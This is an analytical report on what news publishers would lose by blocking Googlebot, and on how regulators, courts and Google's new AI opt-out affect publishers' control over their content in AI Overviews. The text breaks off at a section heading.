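Publishers object to Google's AI answers, but Googlebot also supplies ordinary results, the Top Stories box of headlines, the Google News site and app, and Discover. A newspaper that blocks Googlebot gives up nearly all of these, keeping only the bare links that Google can show for pages it hasn't read.

For most news sites, Discover would be the largest loss. NewzDash, which tracks how news sites perform in Google, analysed more than 400 publishers worldwide. Discover supplied 67.5% of their Google traffic in the fourth quarter of 2025 and web search 27.4%, PPC Land reported. In 2023 web search led Discover by 51.1% to 37.0%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Traffic To News Publishers Drops From 51% To 27%*. Chartbeat's page views for February 2026, also reported by PPC Land, point to almost the same split as in late 2025.

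The NewzDash figures suggest that with a full block, a typical publisher in the sample would lose about five visits from Discover for every two from search, although its dispute with Google is mostly about search. The figures are shares, not counts of visits, so they don't support PPC Land's headline, which described the change as publishers losing half their Google search traffic.

Publishers can lose Discover visits without blocking anything. *Reach Says Google Discover Declines are Hitting Traffic Harder Than Search* (Cross-Kovoor, 2026) reports that Google traffic to Reach, which owns the Mirror and the Express in the UK, fell 46% in the second half of 2025 after a fairly stable first half. Across Chartbeat's network, though, search traffic fell faster than Discover traffic.

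Top Stories matters most on big news days. Goodwin (2026) reported in *Google Search clicks to news publishers rose 8x on Election Day* that the click-through rate climbed from 2.6% to 6.3% during the US elections of November 2026, when Google showed live results and Top Stories instead of AI Overviews. If the eightfold rise in clicks covers the same searches, impressions must have more than tripled, since the higher click-through rate explains only a 2.4-fold rise. Days like this don't show up in a quarterly average. A newspaper that had blocked Google would have missed a large audience that it wasn't losing to AI answers.

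Many people also reach a site by typing its name into Google. With a full block, the newspaper would probably lose only some of these visits. Google could still list the home page, because other sites link to it, and a reader who wants that newspaper will probably click even without a description. The newspaper is more likely to lose someone who types its name and "bridge", because Google won't have crawled the article. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no detectable effect of AI Overviews on searches for a particular site, so these may be the visits for which publishers have least reason to complain about AI Overviews.

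### News sites that blocked AI crawlers

In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) studied what happened after large news sites told AI companies' crawlers to stay out. In the December 2025 version, they reported that total visits fell 23.1%. Visits fell 13.9% in a panel of American households that records human browsing on desktop computers. In an April 2026 revision, they put the loss at about 7%. PPC Land later treated the 7% figure as coming from a separate study, but it comes from the same project.

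They used archived robots.txt files to find when each site first blocked an AI crawler. The sites did so at different times from mid-2023 onwards, which allowed a comparison economists call difference-in-differences. Suppose one newspaper blocks in September and another waits until December. If visits to the first fall 10% between August and October, and visits to the second fall 4%, the method attributes the extra 6 percentage points to the block. Like the comparison of Wikipedia's language editions, it assumes that visits to both would otherwise have changed at the same rate.

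The gap between 23% and 7% is due partly to the switch from monthly to weekly visits and partly to updated methods, according to PPC Land (2026). The first version compared blockers only with sites that would block later, and its Similarweb data ran to July 2025, more than a year after AI Overviews launched. The revision added sites that never blocked, counted only the first six weeks after a block, and ended its data in May 2024, just before the launch.

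The 7% figure is the better estimate. A loss could grow from 7% to 23% over time, but other changes are also more likely to affect the result over a longer period.

There is decent evidence that the blocks caused some of this fall. Traffic to the two groups had moved together before the blocks, and the revision found similar falls in data from Similarweb, Semrush and the household panel. The researchers also repeated the analysis with false treatment dates or false comparison groups, 50 times in each of three designs, and never got a larger fall than the real one. They found that none of the 24 sites that blocked had changed its robots.txt rules for Googlebot or Microsoft's Bingbot at the same time.

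But the estimate is imprecise. The Similarweb figure could be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, and the ranges for the other two sources include zero. Only about six of the 30 main sites never blocked, and the 30 include ESPN, BuzzFeed and the BBC, so there is little reason to expect their traffic to rise and fall together. A publisher that blocked AI crawlers might also have tightened its paywall in the same few weeks, and its robots.txt file wouldn't show that.

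The results for smaller publishers give more reason to doubt the method. In the first version, human visits to mid-sized sites rose by about 60% after they blocked OpenAI's crawler. It's hard to believe that the block brought in that many readers, so the estimate probably reflects other differences between the sites. The estimates for large sites may have the same problem. In the revision, the estimate for publishers ranked 101 to 500 was still positive.

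It's also unclear how a block could reduce visits by 7% in six weeks. Zhao and Berman favor the explanation that chatbots stopped mentioning publishers that blocked AI crawlers, so fewer people remembered to visit those publishers directly. But chatbots sent publishers few readers in 2023, and blocking a training crawler doesn't remove articles from models already trained on them. Blocking also doesn't reliably keep a site out of AI answers. PPC Land cites later research by BuzzStream, a marketing software company, which found that about 71% of the leading news sites that blocked ChatGPT's live retrieval bot still appeared in AI citations.

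None of these sites blocked Googlebot, so they kept all their Google listings. Even the 23% figure isn't an upper limit on the losses from a full block, because a site that gets half its visits from Google could lose far more.

### Germany and Spain in 2014

Two European copyright disputes come closer to a full block. In October 2014, Axel Springer refused to let Google show snippets and thumbnail images from four of its German sites, including Die Welt's, without paying for them. Google kept listing the articles, but with headlines only. Within two weeks, visits to those sites had fallen by almost 40% from Google Search and almost 80% from Google News, and Axel Springer gave in.

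Axel Springer's loss of search traffic is close to the 45% that publishers lost in Google's own test of cut-down results. Axel Springer wanted to show how much power Google had over publishers, and Google had the opposite aim, so neither figure is neutral, but their similarity makes both more believable. A full block should lose a publisher more traffic, since people could still see and click on Axel Springer's headlines.

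Google shut the Spanish edition of Google News in December 2014 because a new law would have made it pay for showing extracts and didn't let publishers waive the fee. The edition didn't reopen until 2022. Google Search listed Spanish newspapers throughout the closure.

Calzada and Gil (2020), in *What Do News Aggregators Do?*, found that the closure of Google News in Spain cut daily visits to Spanish news sites by 8% to 14%, with larger losses at smaller sites. In Germany, they found no significant effect across all the sites that refused Google's terms, but visits to Axel Springer's sites fell by 8%. That is reasonably consistent with the company's own figure of a 40% loss in visits from Google Search, which would reduce its total visits by 8% if Search supplied a fifth of them.

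*The Impact of Aggregators on Internet News Consumption* (Athey, Mobius and Pal, 2021) tracked individual readers, comparing Spanish users of Google News with similar people who didn't use it. After Google News closed in Spain, its former users consumed about 20% less news overall and viewed about 10% fewer pages on publishers' sites. Small publishers accounted for most of the loss, and large ones had no significant fall. Readers apparently went directly to large publishers they knew, but read less breaking news and less about subjects that those publishers covered poorly.

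This is mildly encouraging for a company like USA Today Co., whose main newspaper most American readers could name. But people who used Google News were already interested in news, and many had favourite newspapers. Someone who finds a recipe through a search may not notice which site it was on. The Spanish closure also affected every publisher, whereas if only one publisher blocks Google, its rivals stay in the results.

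### A break-even estimate for People Inc.

People Inc. publishes enough figures for a rough estimate of what a full block would cost it. Google search supplied about 70% of its traffic five years ago, according to AdExchanger's *People Inc. Says Who Needs Google?*. Press Gazette (2026) reported that Google's share of visits to the company's main sites fell from 55% in the first quarter of 2024 to 34% a year later and 25% in the first quarter of 2026. By the second quarter it was about 21%, according to Tobitt.

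The revenue at risk each quarter is the company's digital revenue, multiplied by the share that depends on website visits, multiplied by Google's share of those visits. The calculation assumes that:

- digital revenue is $253 million a quarter, as in the first quarter of 2026
- 57% of it depends on website visits, since the company put the rest at 43% in the second quarter
- Google supplies 21% of visits
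- advertising prices and the company's costs stay the same

The result is about $30 million a quarter. It would have been $79 million with Google's 55% share from early 2024 and everything else unchanged. If the 21% excludes Discover, the $30 million estimate is too low.

The full $30 million is at risk only if a visit from Google earns as much as any other visit and none of the lost readers come back by another route. The table varies both assumptions:

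| What a visit from Google earns | No readers return | A quarter return | Half return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as an average visit | $15m | $11m | $8m |
| As much as an average visit | $30m | $23m | $15m |
| Half as much again | $45m | $34m | $23m |

Readers could return by typing the address, opening an app or following a link in a newsletter. Press Gazette (2026) quoted Chartbeat's chief executive, John Saroff, as saying that internal traffic and dark social (visits with no recorded source) were "rising to fill the gap" left by Google. But an internal page view comes from someone already on the site, so it can't replace a lost visit, and dark social grew by only three percentage points.

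People Inc.'s own figures, however, make it seem unlikely that half of the readers lost from Google would return after a block. Even if Google's share of visits to the company's main sites fell from 34% to 21% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which probably overstates the drop, visits from everywhere else still fell from about 1.43 billion to 1.27 billion. Some readers may have switched from Google to direct visits, but too few to make up for losses elsewhere.

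The value of a Google visit is harder to judge. Somebody who searches for the best slow cooker and buys one through a link can earn People Inc. a commission, while somebody who checks a cooking time and leaves earns it very little. In the third quarter, the company's digital advertising revenue fell 8% while visits fell 26%, so advertising revenue per visit rose by about 24%. The lost visits may therefore have been worth less than average. Advertisers may also be paying a growing premium for good web pages as these become scarcer, which is the company's explanation, according to VideoWeek.

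The estimate of $11 million to $30 million assumes that at most a quarter of readers return and that a Google visit earns 50% to 100% as much as an average visit.

If a block cost People Inc. $23 million a quarter, the company would need about $91 million a year in new income to break even, perhaps from a licensing deal with Google. That is about one and a half times the $60 million a year that Google agreed to pay Reddit in 2024, according to PPC Land. Digiday's *People Inc. strikes Microsoft AI licensing deal* (2025) reported that OpenAI pays the company a lump sum and Microsoft pays it according to use. Those deals wouldn't offset the loss, because People Inc. gets that money whether or not it blocks Google.

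A block also wouldn't win back many of the clicks lost to AI Overviews. The summaries appear for almost 70% of People Inc.'s top 10,000 search terms, according to Press Gazette. If each one cuts clicks by 38%, as in the April draft of Agarwal and Sen's experiment, then removing them all would raise the company's visits from Google by about 36%, and its total visits by about 8%. (This estimate treats all the search terms as equally popular and ignores AI Mode.) But a block would lose People Inc. the 21% of its visits that come from Google without removing the summaries, because Google could write the same answer about roasting a chicken from other sites' recipes.

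People Inc. also has a financial reason to wait. If its revenue from Google's visits starts at $23 million a quarter and falls by 40% a year, the rate at which Chartbeat's publishers lost search visits, it would earn about $76 million from those visits over the next year by staying. Blocking Google after that would cost it about $45 million over the following year. It makes sense for Vogel to keep the option of a block but delay using it, unless blocking early would get him a much better deal.

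### Advertising sites, subscription sites and news agencies

The same block would affect different businesses very differently. Suppose Google supplies 30% of visits to each of three publishers, and none of those readers return. (The percentages in these examples are invented, apart from Dow Jones's revenue split.)

A site that gets 90% of its revenue from adverts and commissions on its pages would immediately lose 27% of its total revenue under a full block. Reporters' salaries don't fall with traffic, so a loss that large could easily turn a profit into a deficit.

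A subscription site would lose much less of its revenue at first. If it had Dow Jones's revenue mix, with 81% from circulation and subscriptions and 17% from advertising, its initial loss would be about 5% of revenue. All of that would come from advertising, because existing subscribers would keep paying.

The larger cost would come from subscribers the publisher never gains. Suppose a quarter of subscribers cancel each year, the publisher normally replaces them all, and a fifth of the new ones first arrive through Google. After a block, it would have 5% fewer subscribers at the end of the first year, 12% fewer after three years and eventually 20% fewer. Together with the lost advertising, that would eventually cost it about 21% of its revenue. The first few quarterly results might look reassuring while the losses were still growing.

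A block would cost a news agency the least. If Reuters's consumer site brought in 5% of the company's revenue, and all of that depended on visits, Reuters would lose at most 1.5% of its revenue. But newspapers and broadcasters that buy Reuters reports also publish them on their own sites, where Googlebot could still read them, so a block wouldn't keep much of Reuters's reporting out of Google's answers. Politico presumably publishes more of its reporting only on its own site, so it could withhold more from Google.

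### Could a publisher undo a block?

A publisher can remove a robots.txt block in a minute by deleting two lines. Google generally rereads the file within a day, so Googlebot could return soon after. Traffic would take longer to recover because Google would need to fetch the pages again, which can take months.

After the block ended, traffic to new stories would probably recover first, since Google checks busy news sites often. Traffic to an archive of recipes or health explainers might take much longer. The publisher would never recover most of the news traffic it missed during the block, because few people search for news once it is out of date.

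There doesn't seem to be any public data on how well a large news site's rankings recover from a full block. Axel Springer's quick retreat is only weak evidence, because Google had kept the publisher's headlines in the results. Some of the sites in Zhao and Berman's study removed their blocks on AI crawlers in 2024, but the study excluded data from after that point, so it didn't measure any recovery.

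Discover is the biggest uncertainty. Google chooses Discover articles partly based on what each person has read before, so a publisher that had been away for months might have to win its readers back.

A company with many titles could test this by blocking Google from one of them. If People Inc.'s 19 main brands were all the same size, blocking one for a quarter would cost about $1.6 million, even if no readers returned. Blocking a small brand would cost less. The test would measure how many readers come back on their own, though it might overstate the number if some followed links from the company's other sites, which would still appear in Google.

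## What have regulators and courts required of Google?

Blocking Google's crawler completely is so damaging to publishers that they have asked regulators and courts for a less damaging way to keep their work out of AI answers. In June 2026 the CMA, the UK competition regulator, ordered Google to provide one for AI answers shown in the UK. The European Commission has been investigating a similar complaint for a year, apparently without reaching a decision, and a US federal judge has dismissed three lawsuits.

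### The CMA's legal basis

The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a digital activity and then set rules for its conduct there. The CMA designated Google in general search on 10 October 2025. To impose its rule, the CMA had to show that the rule served a purpose listed in the Act, would work, and had drawbacks that weren't out of proportion to its aim. It didn't have to prove that AI Overviews were illegal, because designation doesn't mean that a company has broken the law.

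The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, dated 3 June 2026, contains the binding text of the publisher conduct requirement. The CMA relied on two of the Act's purposes, fair dealing and "trust and transparency". It used one power to stop Google from requiring or encouraging publishers to use its AI services alongside its traditional search engine, a practice very close to the one publishers had complained about. Two further powers let the CMA require Google to give publishers clear information and present their options fairly.

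The CMA judged the benefits "potentially very large", although it couldn't give a precise figure and Google called its estimates overstated. The CMA expected the costs to be fairly low, partly because Google had announced in March that it was already developing an opt-out for AI search features.

Most of the duties took effect on 3 December 2026:

| Duty | What Google must do | In force from |
|---|---|---|
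| Control over AI use | Let publishers withhold content that Google crawled for search from AI training and grounding, in Search and in other products | 3 December 2026 |
| Control by directory | Let a site withhold one section from grounding in AI search features | 3 December 2026 |
| Control by page | Let a site withhold a single page from grounding in AI search features | 3 March 2027 |
| Explanation | Publish clear information on how it uses publishers' content in AI and what each control does | 3 December 2026 |
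| Metrics | Give publishers detailed figures on how users engage with their content in AI search features | 3 December 2026 |
| Attribution | Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, and give users a clear way to reach them | 3 December 2026 |
| No penalties | Not demote or otherwise penalise publishers for using the controls | 3 December 2026 |

Some publishers and trade bodies, including the Financial Times, thought six months was too long because Google was already building much of what the CMA wanted.

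### What publishers can withhold

In January the CMA had proposed to leave the fine-tuning of AI search models out of the control, but it included fine-tuning after publishers pointed out the loophole. Google objected that its systems also use these models for ranking, so withholding a page from fine-tuning might make Google worse at judging the page's relevance. Google later told the CMA that it didn't expect to need an extra control to comply, which suggests the practical burden was small.

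Page-level control lets a newspaper keep an investigation out of AI answers while leaving its event listings in. Google argued that this would require it to crawl pages repeatedly and would confuse users. The CMA found no evidence that more crawling would be needed, and noted that Google already offers other page-level settings, such as the nosnippet rule. But it accepted that Google needed nine months to do the engineering.

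Publishers didn't get separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode. The Professional Publishers Association and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, warned that a publisher might feel it had to stay in AI Overviews because they are so prominent, and would then have to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA thought more controls would make the choice too complicated, and had seen no evidence that publishers needed them. Separate controls have also become harder to define since Google connected the two features in May.

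Google is not allowed to get around a refusal by, for instance, paying another company to crawl the site, but it can still use withheld articles that appear in open-source datasets. The Financial Times and Guardian Media Group were among those who objected to this exception. The CMA replied that such datasets are open to anyone. That addresses the concern that Google would gain an advantage over its rivals, but it doesn't help a newspaper that doesn't want Google to use its articles. The exception matters mostly for training, because datasets are rarely current enough to use in answers about today's news.

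Several respondents wanted Google to ask publishers for permission before using their work. Under an opt-out, Google can use the work of any publisher that hasn't opted out, including small ones that have never heard of the setting. The CMA kept the opt-out and treated copyright as a separate matter, on which the UK government was still developing its policy.

### Figures and credit

The CMA expects Google to report impressions, clicks and click-through rates for its AI search features separately from the rest of Search. Many publishers also wanted separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google said these would be too volatile to be useful, and the CMA did not require them.

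Google did not add AI click figures to Search Console until 1 December, two days before the UK deadline of 3 December. On 2 November it had nothing to announce, according to *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* (Southern, 2026). On 30 November, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026) was still advising site owners to prepare for the deadline.

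The CMA also expects Google to label visits so that a publisher can see whether a reader came from an AI feature or an ordinary result. Search Console gives only totals. With labels, a newspaper could test Google's claim that clicks from AI Overviews are higher quality by using its own analytics to check whether those readers stay longer or subscribe more often. The CMA preferred labels to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more.

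The duty to credit sources is much looser. Google may balance it against the user's experience, "design aesthetics" and the variety of sources, so it has considerable freedom over how visible the links are. Publishers had asked for "prominent" credit or a minimum standard. Google warned that strict rules might force it to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. The CMA dropped a draft test of whether a source had made a "significant contribution" to an answer, because this was too hard to judge.

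The CMA also dropped its plan to make Google publish accuracy statistics, mainly because Google's competitors wouldn't have to publish theirs, so nobody could compare them. It refused to order a special complaints process for wrongly credited work because Google might have to handle complaints from a large share of several billion websites. If an AI Overview credits the newspaper's bridge story to a rival, the newspaper can give the answer a thumbs-down or, from March, withdraw the page.

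### Demotion, retaliation and the UK limit

Paragraph 9 of the CMA's notice forbids Google from lowering a site in the ordinary search results because it used the opt-out. Publishers would struggle to spot a breach because Google changes its rankings constantly. A newspaper that opts out in January and falls from third place to fifth in February can't tell why. The CMA has a better chance of finding out because it can demand Google's internal records.

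The examples of penalties in paragraph 9 concern search results outside AI features. If the newspaper withholds its investigations but leaves its recipes in, it's less clear whether Google could respond by citing the recipes less often in AI Overviews.

The duties on control, transparency and attribution apply only to AI output shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. USA Today Co. therefore has a right to keep its articles out of AI Overviews in the UK but not in the US. The order also gives British publishers no control over AI answers shown overseas, where the Guardian earns 38% of its revenue, according to the CMA.

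The CMA chose this limit after Google objected that the draft could cover foreign publishers' content shown to foreign users. Google already tracks where its users are, so it can apply the limit in practice. The limit also gives British and foreign publishers the same choice when they compete for UK readers.

The ban on penalties has no such limit. The CMA added paragraph 9 because it recognised that publishers might hesitate to opt out in the UK if they thought Google would demote them elsewhere. Google may not punish the Guardian for opting out in Britain by lowering its pages in American results. Proving such a penalty would presumably require the CMA to investigate rankings in another country.

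Google has promised to extend the controls worldwide, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*. Because the extension is voluntary, the CMA couldn't stop Google from withdrawing the controls outside the UK.

The order lasts until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA changes or cancels it. Google must report on its compliance every six months for the first year, and then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The reports will include data on how much publishers use each control. Several publishers and trade bodies wanted an independent audit at the start. The CMA decided against one, but it can still commission an outside review if it has concerns. It can also fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a conduct requirement.

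### Would separate crawlers work better?

Many respondents wanted crawler separation instead. The BBC, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group, the News Media Alliance and Cloudflare were among those who told the CMA that its controls were a poor substitute.

If Google ran separate crawlers for search and AI, the regional newspaper could allow the first and refuse the second in its robots.txt file. Its server logs would record every visit from each, and a firewall could stop the AI crawler if it ignored the rule. With an opt-out, the newspaper has to trust Google to leave the bridge article out of AI answers.

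Trust was one of the main arguments for separate crawlers, but publishers would still have to trust Google not to pass the search crawler's copy of an article to its AI systems. The CMA made this point, and concluded that somebody would have to monitor what happens inside Google under either system. Publishers can partly check grounding themselves by searching for their own stories and seeing whether the AI answers cite them. They can't easily check training, and server logs wouldn't help with that.

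Publishers would still learn from the logs how often Google collects pages for AI. A few trade bodies and publishers thought this would help them negotiate payment, but the CMA decided that publishers didn't need the information to make a proper choice. The number of fetches might also be a poor guide to price, since Google can fetch an article once and use it in thousands of answers.

Some supporters argued that separation would make it easier for publishers to manage access to their work through outside tools and marketplaces. That seems right, because a company like Cloudflare could block an AI crawler or charge for its access without Google's help. Cloudflare would also gain business from separation, although it has since accepted a robots.txt label as a way to refuse AI training.

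Google called separation an "extreme structural remedy" that would disrupt Search and bring consumers no tangible benefit. Microsoft and Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also thought it disproportionate. Microsoft has its own interest in the issue because Cloudflare also classed Microsoft's crawler, Bingbot, as mixed-purpose.

The argument was mostly about cost. A second crawler covering the whole web would fetch a vast number of pages that Googlebot already fetches, using more of Google's computing power and more of each site's. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said the extra load on their own servers wouldn't matter much. The CMA replied that small costs add up across all the sites in Google's index. If the load cost each site 10p a year (an invented figure), two billion sites would pay £200 million in total.

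A few critics pointed out that Google already runs several crawlers, but the others are much smaller than Googlebot. The CMA noted that Googlebot made about half of all web crawls in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for the rest of its crawlers. The Association of Online Publishers observed that Microsoft and OpenAI use separate crawlers. This shows that separation is technically possible, but is little indication of what it would cost Google. Microsoft also isn't a very good example, given how Cloudflare classifies Bingbot.

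The CMA relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, which is a weakness because Google had an incentive to make them high. Critics said the estimates assumed that Google would also duplicate its other infrastructure. The CMA answered that the cost of crawling twice might alone be enough to decide the matter.

Google could perhaps avoid crawling twice by checking a site's rules for both purposes and then fetching each page once. But the AI crawler would then be only a label, much like Google-Extended, and publishers could not see its visits separately in their logs or block it with a firewall. The main advantages of separation are therefore hard to get without a second crawl.

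The CMA concluded that the two remedies would be comparably effective and chose the cheaper one. This seems reasonable as long as Google's controls work. If Google ignored refusals, separation would look better, because publishers could enforce at least part of it themselves.

### Why the CMA didn't order payment

The order doesn't require Google to pay publishers. The CMA expects the right to withhold content to help them negotiate, since Google could no longer count on having their work and would have to offer something for it. Some respondents doubted this, arguing that AI Overviews are now so prominent that many publishers won't dare to leave them. DMG Media and the consumer group Which? wanted the CMA to speed up its work on fair terms.

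In a joint response to the consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen proposed compulsory licensing. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gave publishers the right to refuse the use of their work or charge for it, but Davies and Cohen argued that Google's bargaining power had undermined that right. The same could happen in the UK, because the CMA's order also gives publishers a right to refuse and then leaves them to negotiate.

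On 13 July 2026 Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, wrote to Baroness Keeley, who chairs the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Cardell said the CMA would monitor what publishers are paid. If the order didn't secure "a fair exchange of value", the CMA was ready to take further measures, "including work on payment for content if needed". She gave no deadline and didn't say how the CMA would decide what was fair. Publishers probably won't get a payment order soon, because Cardell committed only to work on payment and any new requirement would have to go through consultation.

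### The European Commission's investigation

On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google had broken EU competition rules by using publishers' content and YouTube videos for AI. It set out to examine whether publishers could refuse this use without losing access to Search, and whether Google's access to the material put rival AI developers at a disadvantage. Unlike the CMA, the Commission must show that Google abused a dominant position before it can impose a fine.

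*Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about Google's new opt-out in the summer of 2026, with answers due by 28 August. Reuters also reported the inquiry in *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). The questions suggest the Commission is considering whether the opt-out addresses its concerns. The Commission can close a competition case by making a company's promises legally binding, which would give European publishers a firmer right than Google's voluntary extension of the UK controls. An opt-out wouldn't settle whether Google should pay for content it has already used.

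Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and within three weeks French daily newspapers had complained to the national competition authority, according to Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026). The French case is separate from the Commission's.

At the end of October, five French publishers' groups, including those for magazines and independent online news, sent the Commission evidence from the launch. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, noted that a fine could reach 10% of Google's global annual revenue. French publishers can compare their traffic before and after the launch date, but they will have to allow for the summer holidays, when people may read less news.

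The investigation was still open when the French groups made their submission, and the Commission seems not to have reached a decision by early December. It has no legal deadline for competition cases of this kind, which often take several years.

### Penske Media's lawsuit

Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued Google in a federal court in Washington in September 2025. Its main argument was that Google used its dominance in search to force publishers to supply content for AI answers. In a filing of February 2026, described in PPC Land's *Penske Media says Google's forced choice broke longstanding web bargain* (2026), Penske defended three antitrust claims:

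- Coercive reciprocal dealing, in which a powerful company will do business with others only if they supply something in return. Here, that would be content for AI in return for a place in Search.
- Unlawful tying, in which a company makes people accept one product or arrangement in order to get another.
- Monopoly maintenance, in which a company protects an existing monopoly by unfair means.

Google argued that it had only refused to deal with Penske on Penske's preferred terms, according to Law360's *PENSKE MEDIA CORPORATION et al v. GOOGLE LLC et al*. American law generally lets a company, even a monopoly, choose whom it does business with and on what terms, with narrow exceptions. On this view, Google did not have to include Penske in its index, so it was free to offer a place there that came with AI answers.

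Judge Amit Mehta dismissed the case on 30 September 2026, along with a similar one from Chegg, an education technology company. He found that the companies had shown only an "expectation" that Google would send them visits if they made their content available for free, and wrote that "an expectation is not an agreement." *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) and *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reported the decision.

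Publishers had long treated the exchange of pages for visits as a bargain. Mehta's description of it is accurate, since Google never promised anyone a particular number of visits. But the lack of a contract is also partly why publishers have so little protection when Google changes how it uses their pages. The ruling is at least consistent with their freedom to block Googlebot, since doing so wouldn't break any agreement.

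In 2024, in the US government's case, Mehta had ruled that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so he can hardly have doubted its power there. He objected to how the companies had used antitrust law. They had also argued that in a competitive market Google would have to pay to republish their work or train on it. According to *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), Mehta wrote that he wasn't "unsympathetic" to publishers but that antitrust law couldn't take the place of legislation. The UK Parliament had already passed such legislation, so the CMA could act without proving that an agreement existed.

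It was Mehta's second such ruling of the year. In March he dismissed a lawsuit by Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, which own local news sites in Arkansas and Mississippi. Law360's *Google Defeats News Publishers' Antitrust Suit Over AI Tools* (2026) reported that he found the publishers lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, and hadn't plausibly alleged that Google had monopoly power in online news.

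Penske and Chegg had the right to appeal. The ruling did not decide the copyright question, so publishers could still argue that Google needs a licence to write answers from their articles. For now, American publishers have no order like the CMA's, and the opt-out they use depends on Google continuing to offer it.

### The Munich ruling on false answers

In June 2026 the Munich I Regional Court held Google liable for false claims in its AI Overviews because it considered the summaries Google's own words. The summaries had falsely linked two local publishers to scams, according to So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, wrote that the court's reasoning could apply to every AI service that answers questions.

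The publishers were suing over their reputations, so the court didn't have to decide whether Google may use articles without paying for them. But its reasoning makes it harder for Google to present an AI answer as another kind of search result. A list of links mostly shows what other people have published, but an AI Overview can add claims that its sources didn't make. For example, if a newspaper reports that a bridge is shut and an AI Overview wrongly adds that the builder committed fraud, the builder could sue Google over the added claim.

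The same reasoning might help Google in a copyright case. Copyright generally protects how a journalist writes a story but leaves others free to report the facts in it. Google could argue that a summary in its own words takes only the facts. Publishers could reply that Google still had to copy the whole article to write the summary.

Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) called the judgment ground-breaking, because courts have so far made few rulings on generative AI. But it came from a regional court, and other German courts don't have to follow it. Google publicly disputed it within days. If higher courts agree with the Munich court, Google will have a stronger reason to base its answers on reliable reporting, and perhaps to show fewer AI Overviews about named people and companies.

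## Does Google's AI opt-out remove the reason to leave Search?

The opt-out removes part of the reason. Since 31 August 2026, publishers anywhere in the world have been able to take their articles out of Google's AI answers and keep their ordinary search listings, which most couldn't do in July. However, Google still shows AI answers and writes them from other sites' pages. If the regional newspaper opts out, Google can't use its bridge story, but a driver can still learn from an AI Overview that the bridge is shut.

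A full block has the same weakness, and it also removes the newspaper's ordinary listings. So a publisher that mainly wants to keep its work out of AI answers now has little reason to block Googlebot, apart from any pressure a block would put on Google. Neither the opt-out nor a full block does much to bring back lost readers.

### How the control works

Google announced the AI opt-out on 3 June, the day the CMA made one compulsory in the UK. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* described a new Search Console setting that the company would test with some UK site owners before releasing it globally. Google began acting on site owners' choices on 17 June, according to Search Engine Journal's *What Opting Out Of Google's AI Search Features Means Now*. The setting started to appear in American accounts in July. Google released it worldwide on 31 August (Abu-Fadel,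 2026, *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google's AI opt-out*), about six weeks after Bruell's article.

No American court has ordered Google to offer the control. Judge Mehta declined to do so in the government's monopoly case in September 2025 because he had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Radsch (2026) argued in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that Agarwal and Sen's experiment has since supplied the missing evidence, though too late for that case.

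Google's *Search generative AI control*, a help page from the test period, gives site owners three options:

- Include the site, which is the default. Google can link to its pages in AI features and ground answers in them.
- Exclude the site. Google does neither, and the site gets no visits or impressions from those features.
- Inherit the setting of a larger "property", Search Console's word for a site or part of a site that an owner has registered.

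A newspaper can treat its sections differently. If it excludes its whole domain, every section inherits that setting by default, but it can then register its recipe directory as a separate property and include only that. When settings conflict, Google uses the one closest to the page.

The newspaper has to choose the right property, though. A property registered for addresses that begin with "https://www." doesn't cover a mobile site that begins with "https://m.", so excluding only that property would leave the mobile site in AI answers.

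Google says a change to the opt-out should take a few days, or longer where its systems still hold older copies. The opt-out works much faster than nosnippet and, unlike nosnippet, lets the newspaper keep the description under its ordinary search link.

Google says it doesn't use the opt-out setting to rank pages or decide what to include elsewhere in Search. In the UK, the CMA also bans Google from penalizing publishers for opting out.

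After a publisher opts out, Google can still use its pages to improve Search as a whole, for instance to improve how its systems process the language of queries. The setting also doesn't affect AI training, and 9to5Google reported that it doesn't cover the Gemini app. A publisher that objects to those two uses needs to block Google-Extended as well. One that objects to Google using its pages to improve Search would still have to block Googlebot.

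### One setting for several features

The opt-out covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Discover together. Eilidh Wilson, head of policy at the Professional Publishers Association, complained that publishers have to leave "all these different features, or none of them", Abu-Fadel reported.

The association had already raised this objection with the CMA. If the newspaper gets 1,000 readers a month from AI Overviews and only 50 from AI Mode, it still has to give up the 1,000 to remove its work from AI Mode.

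Discover makes the decision to opt out harder for news sites, since many get more visits from it than from web search. David Buttle, founder of the publisher coalition SPUR, which works on AI standards, argued that publishers may hesitate to opt out when one control affects several Google features, including Discover.

Google says publishers that opt out of its AI features don't risk losing all their Discover traffic. 9to5Google reported that their sites stay in the ordinary Discover feed. Publishers might lose few readers by leaving the AI features, given the weak click-through rates that Wilson-Beales found for them. It's harder to predict how often Google would show a publisher's ordinary card where it now shows a summary.

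### Could opting out cost a Top Stories place?

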